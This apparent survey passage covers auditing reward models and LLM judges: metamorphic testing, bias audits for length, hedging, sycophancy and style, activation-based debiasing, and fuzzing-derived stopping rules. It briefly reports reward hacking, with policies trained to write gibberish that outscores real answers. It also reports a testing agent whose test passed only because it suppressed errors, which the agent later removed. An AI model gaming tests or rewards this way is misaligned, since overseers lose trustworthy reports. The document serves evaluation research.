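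Rewriting twice can remove some of these side effects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a response to remove an attribute, rewrites the result to put the attribute back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For example, suppose a cheerful response with several typos scores 2.0. A gloomy rewrite that also fixes the typos scores 1.7, so cheerfulness seems to be worth 0.3 points. Rewriting the gloomy version to be cheerful again gives a typo-free response that scores 2.5. The two rewrites differ by 0.8 points, which is a better estimate because neither contains typos.

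Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect. Fixing typos fits the first assumption, since the rewriter does it in both directions. Length doesn't fit it very well, because lengthening a response tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses twice, but this can't separate length from detail.

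Another option is to keep the response fixed and change the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores the same response under two prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute such as race or gender. Any difference in score must come from the prompt. The difference may still be justified, for example if the user asks a medical question whose answer depends on sex.

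People can also check the edits before using them, as Dev and colleagues did with their generated test cases. They found nothing to change in three benchmarks of ordinary responses. For a fourth, a language model edited records of an AI agent's work to make the agent break a rule, and the reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 records. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the editing model's safety restrictions, which made it tend to avoid writing harmful behaviour.

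### Properties that don't always hold

Zheng and colleagues give a relation for programs that label text as positive, neutral or negative: changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" shouldn't change the label. This relation is right for labels but wrong for a program that returns a number, since "excellent" is stronger praise. A reward model also returns a number, so testers can't borrow relations from classifiers without checking each one.

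The right property also depends on the quality being scored. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. They applied seven kinds of human-written test from Dev and colleagues' collection to five scorers, for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Only 25 of the 35 combinations suited the scorer's purpose, according to a panel of GPT-5.2 verdicts.

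People share some apparent biases. In a sample of the data behind several open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference would fail a property that forbids any preference for lists. The researchers therefore had three people judge each of 100 counterfactual pairs per attribute and measured how often the reward model disagreed with the majority. This is fairer, but it loses one of the main advantages of metamorphic testing, not needing human labels.

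### Arbitrary thresholds

The 0.2-point threshold in the example above is easy to explain but hard to justify over 0.1 or 0.3. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Reward Auditor*. They edit prompts or responses, measure the drop in the reward model's predicted probability for the preferred response, and reject the model only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a chosen margin. They say the margin has no universal default and users should set it according to how large a drop they can tolerate.

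The choice of unit can also change the verdict. Zang and colleagues divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which in the worked example would give 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.44. If the changes varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the result would double to 0.88, although the phrase would still add 0.35 points on average. The average in points is more informative for a developer who wants to know how many points a policy can gain from a phrase.

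The average change in score isn't always the right measure, though. *EST-PRM* (2026) edits chains of reasoning without changing their correctness, then measures both how much the scores rise and how much their correlation with correctness weakens. If every edited chain gains one point, the average rises but the correlation stays the same, and if the scores are shuffled among the chains, the correlation weakens but the average doesn't change.

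An auditor can reduce the arbitrariness by reporting the result at several thresholds. Ludwick and Hsiao kept a group of ten test cases if at least six were valid, then repeated their analysis with each minimum from five to ten. Their main conclusions held at every threshold.

### Half a million tests on older models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, also by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, is the largest test of this method on language models so far. The researchers searched 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 relations from the 44 that defined any. They implemented 36 of these relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

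These models are now old, and the 18% doesn't describe current ones. The study also didn't test any model as a judge or reward model. It is still useful for what it shows about the method, particularly how often a violated relation points to a real fault.

Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand and judged about 60% of them genuine and the rest false alarms. They sampled equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations with few violations counted as much as those with many. The share of genuine faults among all the violations could be higher or lower than 60%. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

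Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a model could reasonably fail to understand the result. Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers. For example, the software sometimes failed to recognise that two ways of saying "I don't know" meant the same thing. An audit of a reward model avoids this second problem because it compares numbers, but bad edits still cause false alarms.

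Running the tests again didn't separate real faults from false alarms. The researchers reran the tests behind all 99,099 violations nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the violations they had inspected, 21% of real faults and 23% of false alarms failed every time. For false alarms caused by bad edits, the share was 46%, because the edit was just as bad on each run.

The datasets also had correct answers for the original inputs, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of test.

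| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

These figures are rounded percentages of all tests, not of failures. The paper's introduction describes the 11% as failures that labelled tests missed, but some were false alarms. Labelled tests missed these cases because they didn't check the model's answer to the edited input. If the edit was supposed to leave the answer unchanged, a tester could have caught many of them by using the original input's label for the edited input too.

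The 27% is a bigger problem for metamorphic testing. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those, often because the model made the same mistake on both inputs. A reward model that consistently overrates confident errors would pass an invariance test for the same reason.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that the method is worthwhile despite the false alarms, because a relation written once can be applied to millions of unlabeled inputs. It recommends starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model or prompt changes. If bad edits cause the same false alarms before and after an update, a jump in the failure rate still suggests something has gone wrong.

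### Agents that write the tests

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the software, and AI agents can now do much of this work. The agent that Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran on 100 Python packages reviews its tests after running them. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is at fault. If a test passes, the agent checks that it could have failed. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

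It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn at random from the top 80% by a language model's score, and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval: 42% to 70%). They judged only 32% both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. After refining the scoring, they reviewed the 21 reports with the top score and found 18 valid.

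Ludwick and Hsiao built a similar agent for LLM judges. It reads the judge's instructions and some example inputs, then works out how six general requirements apply to that judge. One is that adding more of a quality to a text shouldn't lower the text's score for that quality. To test this on a toxicity judge, the agent took a dry sentence about a neighbourhood programme and added a remark comparing a residents' association to a daycare room. The remark contains no swear words, but it is insulting, so the toxicity score shouldn't fall.

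GPT-5.2 checked for three ways a test of this kind can go wrong: the property may not suit the judge, the edited text may not contain the intended edit, or the expected result may not apply to that particular text.

| | Agent-written tests | Human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proposed, counting each scorer separately | 133 | 35 |
| Property suits the scorer | 81% | 71% |
| Edit carried out, if the property suits | 71% | 86% |
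| Valid on all three checks | 57% | 61% |

The agent's properties suited the scorers slightly more often, but a language model had more trouble carrying out the agent's edits, probably because they were more specific. The overall shares are similar, so the agent's main advantage is that it wrote far more tests. These percentages depend on GPT-5.2's judgment, and no person checked them.

Ludwick and Hsiao also have better evidence that the agent's tests measure something useful. They ranked 11 models by their pass rates on faithfulness tests and compared the result with a ranking based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for the agent's tests and 0.10 for the human-written ones. The comparison covers only faithfulness, and the gap is partly because the human-written tests were generic and both good and bad judges passed them at similarly high rates.

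### Is a property still a human specification if a machine infers it?

Whether a property that an agent infers counts as a human specification depends on where the agent gets it. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested one package's function for splitting a dictionary (a table of keys and values) into chunks. It inferred that joining the chunks should restore the original, and found that the function kept returning the first chunk. People had decided what the function was for, and the agent only worked out a consequence. The property therefore seems as much a human specification as one that a tester derives from the same documentation.

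In another package, the agent tested whether a function for calculating Easter always returned a Sunday. It didn't for some years under the Julian calendar, but the maintainers said this was intended, because calendar systems differ. The agent had tested a reasonable expectation that the code wasn't written to meet. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct. Assessing the finished reports also took judgment, since the two reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

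An LLM judge comes with written instructions that an agent can work from. A reward model usually has only its training comparisons and perhaps the guidelines given to annotators, so the agent has to rely more on its own idea of a good response. The properties it writes for a reward model should count as proposals until someone responsible for the model approves them. That person has to check them carefully, since people easily miss mistakes in rules that a machine has proposed.

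An audit is still specification-driven when an agent writes the properties before seeing any scores, even if nobody would have thought of those properties unaided. If the agent reads the scores first and then proposes a property that explains them, it is doing the same job as the searches for general biases, and the property needs to be tested on new responses.

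## What audits of stated properties have found

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for five suspected biases, using mainly answer keys to identify failures. The biases concern response length, expressions of doubt, agreement with the user, the order of options in a question, and the writing styles of particular language models. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-V2 family, including Skywork-V2-8B, the model that favoured triple spaces. Another comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

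### Length, hedging and agreement

For the length test, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many school mathematics problems. The two were about equally long, averaging 171 and 184 words. A language model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often before and after the expansion.

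| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
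| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and it looked accurate only when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models often chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the drop may also be due to mistakes in the expanded correct solutions, since a model with only 8 billion parameters wrote the expansions.

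The result also depends on the measure of length bias. The Allen Institute model lost 25 points of accuracy on the long solutions, which looks like a strong bias against length. But across all the responses in RewardBench 2, its scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.37). That figure combines different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may get higher scores. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

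In the hedging test, some answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The property is a ranking of four responses:

$$r(C) \ge r(C_U) \ge r(I_U) \ge r(I)$$

where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one and the subscript $U$ marks the hedged version. Hedging should cost a correct answer little and should help an incorrect one. Instead, on the exam questions of MMLU, Skywork-V2-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. Hedged right answers also lost to confident wrong ones so often that accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. DeBERTa lost the least, partly because it had little accuracy to lose.

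To test for sycophancy, the researchers added the user's own suggestion to the question, as in "I think the answer is X." They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, all five models switched to it in at least 24% of cases. The test also included correct suggestions, which serve as a control. DeBERTa switched away from the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user suggested it, so much of its apparent sycophancy may be instability. The Allen Institute model did so in only 0.4% of cases, so it does seem to follow the user.

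All three tests compare scores on related inputs, so nobody could have found these biases by looking at responses one at a time. Using the same test on every model also shows that progress has been uneven. The larger of the two Qwen-based Skywork models accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than the smaller one, but the Allen Institute model accepted nearly as many as DeBERTa.

### Answer order and model style

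Although a standard reward model scores each response separately, it can be sensitive to the order of options within the user's question. The researchers listed four possible answers as ordinary text and moved the correct one from first place to last. This changed Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy by 24 points on mathematics questions, but by only 1.8 points on MMLU and zero on a third benchmark. An audit that used only one of these datasets would have been very misleading.

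The test for style asks whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. For each response $y$ to prompt $x$, the researchers computed the log-probability per byte under ten language models. Fluent, predictable text is likely under all of them, so they subtracted the median of the others:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

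A high value means the response is unusually typical of model $m$. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations between this value and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, although a few reached 0.2 to 0.4.

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. It is premature to call this a bias, because the test doesn't hold quality constant. The reward models may be rewarding the style itself, or the style may resemble that of good responses. There is also little sign that reward models give higher scores to text typical of the language model they were built on. The smallest Skywork model had a correlation of −0.05 with its own base model, Qwen3-0.6B.

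### Subtracting a bias

The researchers then tried to remove the biases without retraining. Just before a reward model gives a score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged these lists over responses with an attribute, such as hedging, and over matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They removed the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

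$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Suppose $\mathbf{h}$ has only two numbers, the score is half the first plus the second, and $\mathbf{p}$ is (1, 0). Two responses represented by (3, 4) and (1, 4) score 5.5 and 4.5. When α is 1, both become (0, 4) and score 4, so the attribute no longer makes their scores differ.

This worked well for length in most models. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and DeBERTa's preference for long solutions disappeared. Skywork-V2-8B improved by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

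For hedging, the correction brought the average loss of accuracy close to zero in all five models, but this average does not reflect a side effect in Skywork-V2-8B. Before the correction, when the model identified the right answer to a mathematics question, it always scored the direct version above the hedged one, as the property requires. Afterwards, it did so only 60% of the time.

The results for answer order were mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-V2-8B's stayed at about 7.6. When the options appeared as ordinary text, Skywork-V2-8B's gap fell from 24 points to 19.

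The correction worked less well for sycophancy. On one benchmark, it reduced the larger Qwen-based Skywork model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced acceptance of correct suggestions, when the model had been wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that the correction removes apparently represents agreement in general.

*One Bias After Another* puts style in the same resistant category, with less evidence. The researchers didn't try to correct the style bias. They trained a classifier to recognise style from the activations, removed one direction from the activations, and trained a second classifier. The second classifier was close to chance for four of the five models. The result was similar for answer order, which the paper counts as correctable.

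The length, order and hedging corrections together did little harm to general performance, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

Another kind of audit changes the wording of an existing benchmark. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, which gives a better and a worse response for each prompt. They tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models as of December 2024, three of which were language models that choose between two responses.

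Most of the transformations change both responses in the same way. Putting ten quotation marks around a response might justifiably lower its score, but if both responses have them, the better one should still rank higher. Comparing rankings instead of scores avoids the need to decide how much a change of style should lower a score.

Every model lost accuracy, and some fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier that ranked first on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, apparently because it had learned to judge solutions partly by whether the answer was boxed.

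Some of the other failures are easier to excuse. One transformation adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the incorrect one. Another converts text to speech and back, which in one example turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", so a reward model could reasonably give the result a lower score.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Although paraphrasing was the only transformation used in this training, the accuracy lost across all the transformations fell by about half on ordinary chat, from 15.3 points to 7.9. A smaller loss does not always mean better accuracy on transformed prompts, however. On safety prompts, the loss shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 only because accuracy fell even more on the original prompts than on the transformed ones, where it went from 75.3%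 to 73.1%.

Other developers can reuse the transformations because they don't depend on any particular model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reused them to compare its training method with earlier ones on several base models.

### Prefixes that name a group

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained their own reward models on public preference data, including questions and answers from Reddit. They measured two effects of putting short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of responses.

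The first measure compares a response with itself under two different prefixes. In a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice, the version beginning "I am a woman." scored higher than the version with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and higher than the version beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. These figures show that the preference is consistent, not that it is large, since a version that scored only a hundredth of a point higher each time would win every comparison.

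The second measure is the change in accuracy when the prefixes are added to a better and a worse response, which shows whether the preference is strong enough to outweigh quality. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse response cut accuracy by 18 points, from about 79%. In a model trained on questions about human resources, adding "I am a man." to the better response and "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%.

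Models trained on Reddit data favoured women over men and usually favoured Black people over white people, contrary to the biases most often documented in earlier research. They also scored responses with no prefix lowest. Models trained on a dataset of machine-written responses scored responses with no prefix highest, and tended to rank "I am white." above "I am black." A penalty for every prefix would be reasonable, because an AI assistant that claims to be a woman is saying something false, but differences between the prefixes are harder to justify.

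Kumar and colleagues traced most of the bias to the training data, because the base models had different preferences before training and similar ones afterwards. In later work on different attributes, Christian and colleagues found evidence that bias came from the base models. The two results are compatible, but neither supports a general rule about where biases come from. The Llama 2 models are several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reward models.

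### What RewardBench 2 measures and leaves out

Developers more often judge reward models by their overall accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-V2-8B came first with 84.1%, but its results ranged from 98.4% for staying on topic to 66.3% for precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

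The domain with several right answers comes closest to testing a property. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 5, "green" scores 3 and "brown" scores 2. The ranking is correct, but the two right answers are 2 points apart, while "green" beats "brown" by only 1.

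None of the six domains isolates length, formatting, option order or agreement with the user. A bias lowers accuracy only when it favours the wrong response, and it can raise accuracy when it favours the right one. These effects may cancel out, which would help explain how Skywork-V2-8B could lead the ranking despite its bias towards triple spaces and invented details.

Splitting a benchmark can recover some of the missing information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) divided pairs from the original RewardBench by which response had more of a feature, such as length or bold text. The reward model FsfairX was 86.7% accurate overall, but its accuracy was 95.1% when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, a smaller model with a similar overall accuracy of 89.0%, had almost no gap. The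 split is therefore useful for choosing between models, but the two groups contain different questions, so some of a gap may come from differences in difficulty. Small groups can also make the results unreliable. When the better response had less bold text, all three models tested scored either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that the group contained only a handful of pairs.

### CALM's twelve biases

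The standard starting list for LLM judges is CALM, which has twelve types of bias. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled the list from earlier research and extended it.

| Bias | What the test changes |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of the two answers |
| Verbosity | One answer becomes longer |
| Compassion-fade | The answers carry the names of well-known models |
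| Bandwagon | The judge reads that 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | The judge reads something irrelevant, such as that one answerer loves pasta |
| Fallacy-oversight | One answer contains faulty reasoning |
| Authority | One answer cites an invented source |
| Sentiment | One answer becomes cheerful or gloomy |
| Diversity | The judge reads that one answerer belongs to a certain social group |
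| Chain-of-thought | The judge has to solve the problem before comparing |
| Self-enhancement | The judge scores its own answers as well as others' |
| Refinement-aware | The judge learns that an answer is a revised version |

For most types of bias, CALM reports a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Ye and colleagues applied it to six language models and found that even the better ones had significant biases on some tests. Each test used 150 to 500 samples. With 150 samples, a robustness rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between judges could be due to chance.

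Some of the twelve types are less clearly faults than others. A judge that changes its verdict after working through a problem may well be improving, and CALM measures accuracy in that case instead. The list has still been influential, and all seven of BiasScope's starting biases have a counterpart on it.

### The same biases in newer judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on seven biases that closely match types in CALM. Each judge scored single answers from 1 to 10, with and without a cue. The study used 4,500 questions, and each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. Unlike the robustness rate, the change in score shows both the direction and the size of an effect. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score without a cue was 5.84.

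| Cue | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 |
| "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| A few extra explanatory phrases | +0.16 |
| An academic citation | +0.02 |
| A note that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| A note such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" | −0.46 |
| A note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" | −1.56 |
| A claim that the author belongs to a disliked group, such as extremists | −0.94 |

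Two of the best-known biases had almost vanished even in one of the study's weaker judges, where a little extra length raised scores by 0.16 points and a citation had no measurable effect. Unfavourable cues had much larger effects, lowering scores by an average of between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B) across the seven judges. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of at most 0.24 points, counting only the five types that tended to raise them.

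These effects may not all be biases. If 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, that might reasonably count as evidence against it. The fall after a note of praise is harder to explain. Judges may be penalizing the praise itself, or they may be penalizing any irrelevant text at the end of an answer. Adding a neutral note of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

Xu and colleagues also found directions in the activations of three open judges that correspond to the cues, similar to the directions used to correct reward models. Subtracting a direction returned scores to near normal for the three unfavourable cues they tested. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, activations along them helped predict which answers would lose at least a point. When one answer in a pair would lose at least a point and the other would not, the predictions ranked them correctly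 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model reading the text.

This study couldn't test for position bias, because the judges scored one answer at a time, and it did not cover self-preference. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) tested six judges for self-preference and nine of CALM's biases. To measure self-preference, it compared each judge's score for its own answer with the consensus of all the judges, since a strong model may give its own answers high scores simply because they are good. Self-preference was still positive when pooled across the six judges. The judges could share biases that affect the consensus, but this measure only detects self-preference that goes beyond those shared biases.

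*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also lists position among the documented problems, along with verbosity and the family of the model that wrote the answer. But the evidence on length shows why old measurements need repeating. GPT-4.1, the least biased judge in Xu and colleagues' study, is well behind the best models of late 2026, whose biases may differ in both size and direction.

### Do these audits find only what people suspected?

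Critics often say that specification-driven audits can find only the faults people already suspect. The planned audit in *One Bias After Another* fits this criticism. It found two biases that were new for reward models, but the researchers had reasons to look for both. Position bias was well known in language models that choose from a list, and they asked whether reward models had it too. The idea of style bias drew on work by Malik and colleagues, who had found that reinforcement learning worked better when the reward model and the policy shared a base model, which a preference for familiar style could explain.

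The other audits chose their attributes in similar ways. Wu and colleagues adapted most of their transformations from earlier work. Their swap of mathematical formats is a partial exception because they got the idea from a pattern they noticed in the benchmark, but they still suspected that boxed answers affected the scores before they tested this.

The criticism is right about attributes, but it underestimates what an audit can reveal about a named attribute. The newer reward models' lower scores for long solutions, the preference for "I am a woman." and the penalty for praise from reviewers all ran against the usual expectation. The researchers could detect these effects because they measured changes in both directions. Testing only the property "extra length never raises the score" would have missed the newer models' failures on long solutions.

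An audit can miss a bias even when it tests nearly the right attribute. One transformation in Wu and colleagues' audit adds spaces around every punctuation mark, which seems close to the triple spacing that Wang and colleagues' search later found. But the transformation adds the spaces to both responses. If a reward model gave every response the same bonus for extra spaces, both scores would rise equally and the ranking would stay the same, so the model would pass.

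## The chance of hitting a rare failure, and what a clean result shows

An audit may find no failures because the reward model is sound, or because the audit was too small to hit the failures that exist. Suppose a failure affects a share $p$ of all cases, and an auditor draws $n$ cases at random, each independently of the others. A single case misses the failure with probability $1 - p$, so all $n$ miss it with probability $(1 - p)^n$. The chance of hitting it at least once is therefore

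$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Tests | Failure affects 1 case in 100 | Failure affects 1 case in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The auditor needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the common failure, and about 300,000 for the rare one. The rare failure can still matter, because a service that handles a million requests a day would run into it about ten times daily, and training a policy on the score can make it much more common.

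### The rule of three

Now suppose the auditor has run $n$ tests without seeing a failure. A high failure rate would make that a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, it gives a cautious bound of 0.3%, and a best guess would be lower. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, the expected rate after $n$ clean tests is $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.1% here.

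The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, and paraphrases of the same prompt nearly always pass or fail together, the 1,000 tests provide little more information than 100 independent tests. The bound is then close to 3%.

If the oracle catches only 70% of failures, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.3/n$. Judges also raise false alarms, so someone usually has to recheck the reported failures before a result can count as clean.

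Even a correct bound on the failure rate applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those tested. None of the 800 strings of random tokens that Zhang and colleagues tried on Skywork-V2-8B scored higher than GPT-5's answer. If we treat the strings as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the chance that a random string would. But the policies the researchers trained had learned to write a very different kind of gibberish, which nearly always scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

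Establishing a very low bound on the failure rate takes many tests. Böhme (2018) notes in *STADS* that running 100 million tests was unthinkable 25 years earlier, but that Google's OSS-Fuzz service by then ran 10 trillion a day. Reward model audits that rely on a judge run far fewer. At one cent per verdict, 100 million tests would cost $1 million.

### Counting the behaviours seen once

Auditors also have to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company said the decision was based mostly on experience.

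Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how much they missed. In *STADS*, Böhme applies their methods to software testing. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and the behaviour it triggers, such as its path through the program's code, to the animal's species.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next test will show a behaviour that no earlier test has shown:

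$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in $n$ tests. To see why this works, pick any of the tests and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown something new only if no other test had triggered the same behaviour, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ tests. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented this kind of estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War.

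Böhme illustrates the estimate by running a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |

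No input crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new behaviour, so after 12 hours the estimated chance of a crash on the next input was at most 7 in a million. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a tighter bound of about 0.05 in a million.

The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue an audit, and it still works after the audit has found failures. Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 ordinary responses and finds 60 failures, nine of which are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next response will show a new kind of failure is about 9/2,000, or 0.45%.

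That figure depends on how the auditor sorts the failures. Lai and colleagues listed "educational bias" and "educational value bias" separately. If these are the same fault and each name occurs once, the auditor counts two singletons when there should be none. Ecologists have the same problem. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two images showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

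The counts also give a rough estimate of how many behaviours remain unseen: about $f_1^2 / 2f_2$, where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once and $f_2$ the number that have occurred exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of which had occurred twice, and the formula gave about 1,430 unseen paths. AFL found only 448 more in the rest of the week-long run, and by the end the estimate of what remained had dropped to 16, so the 12-hour estimate was about three times too high.

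Both estimates assume that the chance of triggering each behaviour stays the same throughout the run. Adaptive search breaks this assumption. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and tries further changes to it, which makes similar behaviours easier to find. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, then rose sharply, so someone who had stopped before the rise would have thought the search almost complete.

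Böhme found that these errors shrank as runs got longer. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later proposed estimators for searches in which the chance of finding a specific bug rises over time (*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2021). Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues say the problem is still open for estimates of how much code a fuzzer can ever reach.

Another error makes the estimate of risk too high. Pieces of code often run together, so one input can reach a chain of new functions that are then counted as separate discoveries. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this error. An auditor of reward models could make the same mistake by counting bold text, headings and lists as three discoveries when they nearly always appear together.

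Many guided searches of reward models are adaptive too. A policy trained to fool a reward model, like the one that Bukharin and colleagues trained, may settle on a single weakness. Few kinds of failure would then be seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would fall towards zero even if the reward model had many other weaknesses. The estimate is more reliable when the auditor samples ordinary responses from a policy that doesn't change.

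### Random tests or one test per class

A specification-driven audit divides the possible cases into classes, such as responses with extra spaces or responses that flatter the user, and tests each class. Software engineers call this partition testing, and they have argued since the 1980s about whether it beats random testing.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, summarise the dispute over whether partition testing finds more errors than random testing. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos reported that the two methods found very similar numbers of errors, which surprised many people who had expected an advantage from carefully dividing the inputs into classes. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments in 1990 with different settings and found that partition testing always did better, but not by much. In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng showed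 that the result depends on how the failures are spread among the classes.

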